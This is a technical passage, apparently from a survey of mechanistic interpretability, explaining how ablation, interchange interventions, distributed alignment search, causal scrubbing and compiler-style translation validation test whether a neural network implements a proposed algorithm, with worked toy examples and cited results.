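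Failing the equivalence test is only weak evidence against a circuit, because the test counts how often the circuit does worse but ignores by how much. A circuit that did very slightly worse on every input would fail. Passing is also weak evidence, since it means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. Their looser tests, which compare each circuit with random ones, show that the two GPT-2 circuits are far from arbitrary selections. Both reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

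Ablating the entire model by resampling did less damage than ablating only the indirect object circuit or only the greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. So the damage in a necessity test that uses resampling isn't a simple measure of how much of the mechanism is missing.

### When a part matters more or less than it seems

Ablation can miss a part that the network normally uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. They suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units and so favors networks that still work when some are missing.

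McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They compared how much each layer's own output raised the score of the model's top-scoring word with how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. The fall should be at least as large, since ablation may also disrupt later layers, but it was often much smaller. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one would contribute more. Late layers of hidden units, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they offset about 70% of the fall in score. A small drop after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a part does nothing in the intact network.

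Removing a part can also make it seem more important than it is. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's output can hurt performance. The replacement deletes the information the part carried, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head that normally signals "the repeated name is John" might now signal "Susan", a name that appears nowhere in the sentence. Later layers then receive a contradictory mixture that did not occur in training, and this alone may make the output worse.

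To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's inputs. Any constant removes all of the part's information about the particular input, so any additional damage under zero, mean or resampling ablation must come from the inserted value. They measured this for each attention head and each layer of hidden units in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under the other methods came from the inserted value.

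Optimal ablation can also miss useful parts. If a part supplies the same useful value on every input, the best constant is that value, and the part appears to do nothing. Optimal ablation would therefore omit the compiled transformer's position signal from the circuit.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, since small circuits are easier to understand. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has six nodes:

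- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two copies of the same value cancel to 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output is x₂. A circuit here is any set of nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of those nodes is always x₂.

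| Standard | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks it. | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it. | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it. | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes. | {v₁} |

The second row is the trap. Remove v₁ from {v₁, v₂, v₃} and the output is always 0. Remove v₂ or v₃ and it becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂. Every node therefore looks essential in a test that removes one at a time, yet v₁ alone does the job, because v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other. A common search method starts from the whole network and goes through the parts one by one, dropping each part that seems unnecessary. Even if it repeats this until no single part can go, Hadad and colleagues show that it guarantees only local minimality.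 (They also use verification software to certify that some circuits stay close to the network over whole ranges of inputs or replacement values.)

Subset-minimal circuits raise a different difficulty, because one network can have several that work differently. The network here has five: v₁ alone, and four pairs that each combine a copy of x₁ with a copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂. The circuit {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} recovers x₂ by cancelling x₁. These two circuits share no nodes, and each is sufficient by itself.

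Under the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues, a circuit includes a backup part because the backup matters once the main part is removed. A search for the smallest circuit would discard the backup. A researcher who wants to predict how the network responds to damage needs the larger circuit, but the smaller one may be enough for a short account of how the network could produce its answers.

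### Circuits in sparse networks

Tangled connections cause many of these problems, so one response is to train networks with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

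In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one activation is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first activation to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

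Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. A long nested list should therefore dilute the average until the model closes it with one bracket too few. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected error is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers did not select the circuit to produce that error.

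Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fall short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Part of that test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other inputs, instead of its average, and in early experiments even this part was much harder for their circuits to pass. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This high standard has so far applied mainly to networks that researchers have trained to be readable.

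### Which parts matter and what they compute

Engineers fully understand the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used it to test whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to that understanding. They simulated the chip running three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some of the others stopped only one.

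One could call a transistor in this last group a "Donkey Kong transistor", because it is necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. The ablation results are correct, but this natural interpretation of them is wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. That is a reason to use narrow tasks like the indirect object one, although even there a head may do something more general than its name suggests.

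More evidence about a part does not necessarily close this gap. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The clearest case was Qwen adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads damaged this ability much more than others. A simple probe could read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Many researchers would conclude from this evidence that the head signals which operation to perform.

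Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have switched to addition. The copied activation raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the activation from another prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore moving general context, not a specific instruction. None of the heads that passed the first three tests clearly passed this one.

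Despite these failures, the models may still have a movable instruction, because Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and other parts of the network might carry the instruction. The method detected movable information in two control experiments, but neither closely matched the situation in the heads. Still, Quirke's results show that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable without having the role that those properties suggest.

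Ablation can therefore support a component claim if the claim specifies the behavior, the inputs and the replacement values, but it does not show what the component computes. Wang and colleagues rely on other evidence to call certain heads "name movers". The heads attend to the right name, and their weights copy the attended name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Gao and colleagues used ablation to find the 12 nodes that close a string, but had to examine the weights and activations to learn how those nodes do it.

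## The view that interventions must have the effects the algorithm predicts

Ablation can show that a part matters, but some damage from removing it is consistent with many different accounts of what the part does. A stricter test gives the part a specific new value and checks whether the model produces the specific new answer the algorithm predicts. Quirke's last test did this by copying a head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt.

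Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues, a group centered on Stanford University, have developed a theory that a network implements an algorithm when changing the algorithm's variables and changing the matching network states have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know why a network gives an answer, since we can read all its weights and activations. But we lack a way to tell whether a simpler account is true to those details or merely plausible.

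### A swap that decides between P and Q

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, while replacing some of its internal values with the values they take on another input, called the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

Suppose the network that returns x + y + z is run on (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. In the P algorithm, P = x + y is 9 on the source, and putting that 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the Q algorithm, Q = y + z is 12 on the source, and putting that 12 into the base run gives 1 + 12 = 13. The two algorithms agree on every ordinary input but give different results under this intervention, so the network's output can distinguish them. To test the network, the researcher copies the activations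 of a chosen group of hidden units from the source run into the base run and reads the output.

| What the group of units holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| x + y | 12 |
| y + z | 13 |
| x + z | 13 |
| x + y + z | 16 |

One swap can't show whether the units hold y + z or x + z, because the output would be 13 in both cases. A different source, (4, 9, 7), distinguishes them, because the output would be 17 for y + z and 13 for x + z. Stanford AI Lab treats a single successful swap as one piece of evidence in a blog post that uses a similar network. Only agreement between the network and the algorithm on all inputs shows that the units play the same causal role as the variable.

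### The formal definition

Swaps are a practical test of causal abstraction, a relation that the theory defines exactly. Each variable in the algorithm has its own group of network units, and the units that match no variable form a leftover group. The alignment map, τ, gives a rule for reading each variable's value from its group.

Let N be the network and A the algorithm. An intervention i sets one or more whole groups of units to chosen activations, and τ(i) sets the matching variables to the matching values. Write Nᵢ(x) for everything the network computes on input x while i is in force. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

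τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A with τ(i) in force, run on τ(x).

We will get the same values whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The consistency condition of Méloux and colleagues requires this agreement when the network runs undisturbed. Causal abstraction also requires it when someone has changed the network's internal values.

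An abstraction of this kind can leave out detail by ignoring units, treating several units as one variable, or treating many different activations as one value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment is some combination of these three.

Researchers usually don't know the rules for the inner variables in advance, and with interchange interventions they don't have to write those rules down. P is 9 on the input (4, 5, 7), so whatever state a group of units is in when the network processes that input counts as P = 9. If the group were in exactly the same state for (1, 2, 3), that state would also have to count as P = 3, and the hypothesis would fail.

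Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report a score, interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. For one variable V and a set X of inputs,

IIA = (1 / |X|²) × Σ 1[N(b, V from s) = A(b, V from s)],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s in X. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is just ordinary accuracy. With numbers from 1 to 10, our network has 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs of base and source. Researchers usually test only a sample of such pairs, which gives the score a margin of error.

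### Learning where to swap

A swap test requires choosing where in the network to swap activations. Early studies tried one group of units after another, which is slow and misses any variable that shares its units with other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which instead learns where to swap.

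They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has to say whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which makes it right on all four inputs. Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping the first input should change the answer from no to yes. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no.

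The network holds the two inputs separately, but each is spread across both hidden units because the hidden layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the total becomes 1.88 and the answer changes to yes.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer of the network, and choose how many dimensions to give each variable.
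2. Run the network on a base and a source. Multiply each run's activations in that layer by a rotation matrix R, which changes the coordinate axes without losing information.
3. In the base's rotated activations, replace the variable's coordinates with those from the source. Keep the other coordinates, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Measure the gap between the two outputs with cross-entropy, an error that shrinks as the network gives more probability to the answer the algorithm predicts.
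5. Repeat this for many pairs, using gradient descent to adjust R so that the error falls. The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout.
6. Freeze R and compute interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

If the algorithm's variables cover everything that matters in the layer, activity in the remaining coordinates should not affect the behavior. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explicitly includes these coordinates in the hypothesis.

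The last step matters because the search adjusts R to make swaps succeed. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses separate sets of pairs for finding candidate places, choosing settings and computing the final score. A sufficiently flexible alignment map can still pass tests on new pairs when the network does not contain the algorithm. Restricting the map to rotations is one way to limit that flexibility.

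The search also takes a lot of compute because it must be repeated at each layer and token position. Chang and colleagues first compare how swaps at each place change the network's output with how swaps of each variable change the algorithm's output, then learn rotations only at the most promising places. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, this made the search about 20 times faster with similar accuracy.

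### The hierarchical equality experiment

The main demonstration uses the equality task introduced earlier, in which a network judges whether two pairs show the same relation. The obvious algorithm checks whether the items in each pair are equal and then compares the results.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, so that they had a case where the right answer was known. With three possible objects there are 81 inputs, few enough to test every swap. They tested 6,561 pairs of base and source for each equality variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both variables at once. Every swap had the predicted effect.

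Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained three-layer networks on the task, using random vectors as the objects. The networks were perfectly accurate, even on vectors that were not in the training data. The researchers tested three hypotheses about the inner variables, each from an algorithm that solves the task perfectly. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy for each hypothesis across several network sizes and numbers of dimensions. Guessing would score about 0.5.

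| Inner variables in the hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair is equal, and whether the second pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Only whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Only which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The swaps clearly favored the two hypotheses about equality over the one about the first object. The two equality hypotheses are compatible, because the second leaves out one of the first's variables. Without the rotation, the best match between the two equalities and whole groups of units scored only 0.73.

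These scores come from the same pairs that the researchers used to fit the rotation, so they are weaker evidence than scores on new pairs. But overfitting probably doesn't fully explain them, because Chang and colleagues later found accurate matches on the same task with separate test pairs and a different search method.

Units that store x and y separately pass every swap test for x + y, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the units store the sum itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore searched within the dimensions that matched "the first pair is equal" for a smaller part that held the first object. This second search scored only 0.51, so the network had apparently kept only the relation between the objects.

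They got the opposite result with BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Some of the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the relation between the words (whether the first implies the second) and another for whether there is a negation. The algorithm scored 1.00 at layer 9. But the dimensions that matched the relation split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. BERT was storing the two words, from which a later layer could compute the relation. Those dimensions held the relation only in the loose sense that swapping them also swaps the relation.

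### Four algorithms for one language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They instructed Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

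The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task. They also ran the test with random rotations to see what score a match could get without any learning.

| Inner variables in the hypothesis | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
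| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The random scores show that 0.70 is not close to success. Many swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so even a poor hypothesis predicts their results correctly. The first algorithm has the highest score, slightly above the second's, but it is less informative because it does not explain the comparison with the upper limit.

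The matches carried over well to new situations, which is more persuasive than the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the first hypothesis with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then froze it and changed the limits to $2.51 and $5.51. The score was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after. For the second hypothesis, the score fell only to 0.83, both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

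A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the search may have failed to find a good rotation. The method also tests only the algorithms that researchers have proposed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would identify a correct description of the network, but perhaps not the only one.

### Causal scrubbing

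Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, developed a related test, which its *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents as a more rigorous form of ablation. The test makes every swap that should leave the answer unchanged under the claimed algorithm and measures how much of the network's performance remains, rather than checking that a swap changes the answer as predicted.

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence that pairs each node of the simpler graph with a node of the network. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired network node is irrelevant to the behavior.

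In the P algorithm, for example, P is 3 on both the base input (1, 2, 3) and the input (2, 1, 7). The researcher may therefore take the second input's activations at the location where P is supposedly stored and copy them into the base run, and the output should still be 6. If that location holds y + z instead, the copied value will be 8 and the output will be 1 + 8 = 9. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis may come from any input.

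Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run:

1. Pick a random input, and start at the output of the network.
2. For each important node that feeds into the current one, pick a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as before.
3. Compute that node's activation for the new input by applying the same procedure to the nodes that feed into it, and so on back to the start of the network.
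4. For the unimportant nodes that feed into the current one, use their activations on another random input.
5. Compute the current node from this mixture, and record the loss when the procedure reaches the output.
6. Repeat with many inputs and average the loss.

Redwood Research converts this average into the share of performance recovered:

(loss with shuffled answers − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled answers − original loss)

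A score of 100% means the swaps did not worsen the network's performance on average. A score of 0% means the scrubbed network performs no better than the original would with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. Researchers disagree about how to interpret scores in between.

One test case was a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis combined three claims:

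- **Claim 1:** Three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.
- **Claim 2:** The first two heads rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses, and on the first character of the string.
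- **Claim 3:** The third head relies on the nesting depth at every position.

Testing claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of performance, testing claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and testing all three recovered 72%. The drop is natural because a more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, and the full version can mix activations from 51 inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that the account was roughly right but missed some paths or misidentified some of the features the network uses.

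The second case was induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern, in a two-layer attention-only model. On the usual account, a head in the second layer attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. When Redwood Research stated this account precisely, the account recovered only 35% of performance on web text where induction was likely to help.

They then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three tokens in a row instead of one and use more information from the first layer. They also gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Because they made these changes in response to the first score, the 86% is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The original 35% is strong evidence that the first hypothesis leaves out much of what the model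 does.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later commented under the post that the method's core contribution was "to produce negative results about interpretability", and that these results led the team to abandon interpretability research. But another comment reports that the published explanation of how small networks do modular addition held up quite well under the commenter's own version of causal scrubbing.

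### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Both methods copy activations from one run into another. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared them with a third method, which checks each step of the computation separately. They found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

Their simplest example is the hypothesis that every part of a network holds the entire input. Causal scrubbing can replace an activation only with one from an input on which the variable has the same value. Here the variable is the entire input, so each activation is replaced with an identical one and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions can expose the mistake. Suppose we hypothesize that our adding network reads its answer from a place that holds all three numbers, when that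 place really holds x + y. If we copy its activation from the run on (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the network should return 16 if the hypothesis is right, but it returns 9 + 3 = 12.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. If one part of a network feeds two later parts, an ordinary interchange intervention sends the same new activation to both, while causal scrubbing can send each of them an activation from a different input. This puts the network into states that interchange interventions never create, and a false hypothesis may fail only in those states.

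Another objection is that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish hypotheses with the same input-output mapping. Suppose a hypothesis treats a whole stretch of the network as one node that checks whether x > y. For positive numbers, a rival hypothesis that the node checks whether 1/x < 1/y will get exactly the same score, since both checks give the same result on every input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues concede a related point in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the method. The test checks only that inputs with equal values are interchangeable, not that an activation represents a particular value. It therefore cannot tell a place that holds x + y from one that holds 100 − (x + y).

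The objection is correct, but only for details that the hypothesis leaves inside a single node. Although P and Q have the same overall mapping, causal scrubbing can separate them if the hypothesis gives P or Q a node of its own. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the P hypothesis allows a replacement from (2, 1, 7) because x + y is still 3, but the Q hypothesis does not because y + z changes from 5 to 8.

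### Swapping variables together

The formal definition of causal abstraction requires every variable to take the right value after an intervention, but interchange intervention accuracy checks only the final output. Jenner and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can therefore include invented steps without lowering its score, as long as those steps never affect the output. If swapping a variable's value never changes the algorithm's predicted answer, a perfect score is little evidence that the network computes that variable.

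Testing one variable at a time leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that checks in five separate places whether a number is between 5 and 10, then goes with the majority. Under a false hypothesis, two of the places check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both limits, and the network outputs yes if at least four of the five checks pass.

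This hypothesis passes every test that swaps a single place. Changing one of the network's five votes never changes its answer, and the false hypothesis predicts the same. But it fails a test that swaps both of the places that supposedly check for "at least 5", with 1 as the base and 7 as the source. The network then has two votes for yes and three for no, so it answers no. The hypothesis predicts four votes for yes, two from the swapped places and two from the places that check for "at most 10", so it predicts that the network will answer yes.

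For our adding network, a test of the whole P algorithm would swap the place for P, swap the place for z, and then swap both at once, each from a different source. With P from (4, 5, 7) and z from (2, 2, 8), the output should be 9 + 8 = 17 for every base. If the output varies with the base, some information is reaching the answer by a route that the algorithm omits. Swapping P alone would not reveal this, because the rest of the network would still be processing the base.

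Successful swaps therefore support claims about variables only for the places, inputs and sources that the researchers tested. Chang and colleagues similarly write that a high score supports a match "on the evaluated pairs" but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers need successful tests of every variable, both individually and jointly. The hand-built equality network fully meets that standard. Wu and colleagues say that Alpaca implements an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, but they took each swap from a single source, and the best score was 0.86. Their results are good evidence that Alpaca holds and uses the two comparisons, and weaker evidence that it computes its answer from those comparisons alone.

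## The view that a network and an algorithm should be compared as compilers are checked

Researchers using interchange interventions judge a hypothesis by the network's final output, so they test the claimed intermediate steps only indirectly. Software engineers face a similar problem with compilers, which translate code written by people into code a machine can run. A compiler replaces and rearranges steps to make a program faster, and engineers need to know that the result still does what the original did. One method is to compare the internal states of the original and compiled programs at matching points. Some researchers want claims about networks to meet a similar standard.

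### How engineers check compilers

The simplest method is testing. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Kasampalis (*Translation Validation for Compilation Verification*, 2021) still describes uncaught bugs as routine in mature releases of GCC and LLVM, two of the main C compilers.

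Csmith also found wrong-code errors in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its steps preserve a program's behavior, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. About six processor-years of testing on a later version found no wrong code. Random testing is therefore good at exposing errors, but the ordinary compilers had all passed many tests before Csmith found errors in them.

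A more thorough method treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to check whether any input makes two versions of a function return different values. *GCC Translation Validation* (2022) describes a small tool that does this for every input on which the C language defines the original function's behavior. The tool found a few bugs in GCC when its developer ran it on GCC's own test programs. A successful check establishes a function claim for all of those inputs, but it does not show how either version computes its result.

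Translation validation compares the internal workings of a source program and its compiled version. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each translation separately instead of proving once and for all that the compiler is correct. The analyzer returns either a proof or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. In one example, a program reads a number and counts down to 1 before it reads the next. The source program does each round in a single step, but the compiled C code takes several, so their variables match only at one designated line of the C code, where the analyzer compares them.

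### Simulation relations

In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to GCC by comparing each program before and after every compiler pass. The comparison uses a simulation relation, which lists pairs of points in the two programs and, for each pair, equations between the programs' variables. The relation is correct if the programs behave equivalently whenever they start from a listed pair of points and the equations for that pair hold.

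Here is a simplified version of Necula's example, for n of at least 1:

| Line | Original program | Optimized program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i = 0 | i = 0, r = 3 |
| 2 | output g × i + 3 | output r |
| 3 | i = i + 1 | i = i + 1, r = r + g |
| 4 | if i < n, go to line 2 | if i < n, go to line 2 |

With g = 2 and n = 3, both programs output 3, 5 and 7. The optimized one replaces a multiplication with a faster addition. The simulation relation pairs line 2 of each program. It requires i, g and n to be the same in both, and r to equal g × i + 3.

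The relation holds when the programs first reach line 2, because i = 0 and r = 3. We then suppose that it holds at line 2 and follow both programs once around the loop. They output the same number. The new r is g × i + 3 + g, which equals g × (i + 1) + 3, the right value for the new i. Both programs also make the same decision at line 4. The relation therefore holds on every round, and the outputs agree for every g and n.

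Suppose a faulty compiler writes r = r + 2 on line 3. The program passes every test in which g is 2, but the algebra no longer works. A counterexample is g = 3 with n = 2, for which the original outputs 3 and 6 and the faulty version outputs 3 and 5.

An engineer must also decide which behavior has to match. Necula required function calls and returns to match, along with the contents of memory at those moments. Requiring the same sequence of memory operations would reject legitimate optimizations, while a looser standard than Necula's would miss subtle errors. No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, so the tool sometimes raises false alarms, and for some optimizations it did so in about 10% of the compiled functions.

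### What has to change for claims about algorithms

A compiler check can use any simulation relation that works, and Necula's tool finds one automatically. This freedom is harmless when the relation is only a means of proving that the outputs agree, but the claim that a network implements an algorithm is about the intermediate states themselves, so accepting any relation that works becomes a problem.

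The P and Q algorithms show why, because halfway through, one program holds P and z while the other holds x and Q. The equation P + z = x + Q is a correct simulation relation between them, so a compiler check would accept either program as a translation of the other. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) prove that, under mild conditions, every correct transformation has a simulation relation of a certain general kind. We therefore learn little more from the existence of a relation than that the outputs match.

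One remedy is to require that each of the algorithm's variables can be read from the other program's state. The P and Q programs fail this test, and are not strongly equivalent, because two inputs can leave one program in the same state and the other in different states. The requirement can be too strict for compilers. Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues (2003), in *VOC*, treat separately the optimizations that change a program's structure so much that the original's variables can't be mapped to the new program's state. The strictness is appropriate for a claim about an algorithm, since a program restructured that heavily arguably no longer follows the original's steps.

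A check of a network in the style of compiler validation should therefore meet four criteria:

- It states which inputs it covers.
- It states which outputs or other behavior must match.
- It fixes the relation between the network's states and the algorithm's before the test.
- If it fails, it produces a specific input on which the two disagree.

### Exchanging pieces of the algorithm and the network

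Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, come closest to meeting all four. They cut the network into successive parts and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. At each cut they supply a function α, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values as an alignment map does, and a function γ, which translates the algorithm's values into activations.

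They then set out four axioms. Each says that a certain equation must hold for every part of the network on all but a share ε of inputs. Suppose the network N has parts N₁, N₂ and N₃, the algorithm has steps A₁, A₂ and A₃, and α₀ translates the input x. For the second part, the equations are:

| Axiom | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | α₂(N₂(N₁(x))) = A₂(A₁(α₀(x))) | Run the network and the algorithm separately through step 2. The network's state must translate into the algorithm's. |
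| Component equivalence | α₂(N₂(N₁(x))) = A₂(α₁(N₁(x))) | Read the network's state after part 1 and apply only step 2 to it. The result must match the network's state after part 2. |
| Prefix replaceability | N(x) = N₃(γ₂(A₂(A₁(α₀(x))))) | Let the algorithm do the first two steps and the network finish. The output must not change. |
| Component replaceability | N(x) = N₃(γ₂(A₂(α₁(N₁(x))))) | Let the algorithm do only step 2. The output must not change. |

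The prefix axioms are needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, checking the steps one at a time cannot rule out that the whole algorithm is wrong on every input. Tests that swap a single variable can also miss other information about the input that reaches the output by a route the algorithm omits. Prefix replaceability prevents this because the translation γ supplies everything that the rest of the network receives.

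Swaps cannot distinguish a node that holds x from one that holds 1/x, and Palumbo and colleagues also offer a partial solution to this problem. If α and γ must be linear, the two hypotheses can be distinguished, because a linear function of x equals 1/x for at most two values of x.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

The main case study is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, a standard logic problem. Each input is a list of ten clauses, such as "A or B" and "B or not C", with up to five variables. The network predicts whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. It was right on 99.76% of test inputs.

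Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network uses brute force. On their account, it works in three steps:

1. The first layer groups the tokens into clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 hidden units test the formula against different assignments, of which there are 32 in all.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these units is active.

The researchers described the 34 units in two ways. The simple description lists the assignments that activate each unit. For example, one unit is active if the formula is true when only the second and third variables are true. The detailed one uses small decision trees, which can include exceptions. For the same unit, the tree includes two other assignments that switch the unit off if they satisfy the formula.

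The table gives the error rates with the detailed description. They are upper limits at 95% confidence, which Palumbo and colleagues estimated from inputs they had not used to build the interpretation.

| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group into clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Test assignments | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
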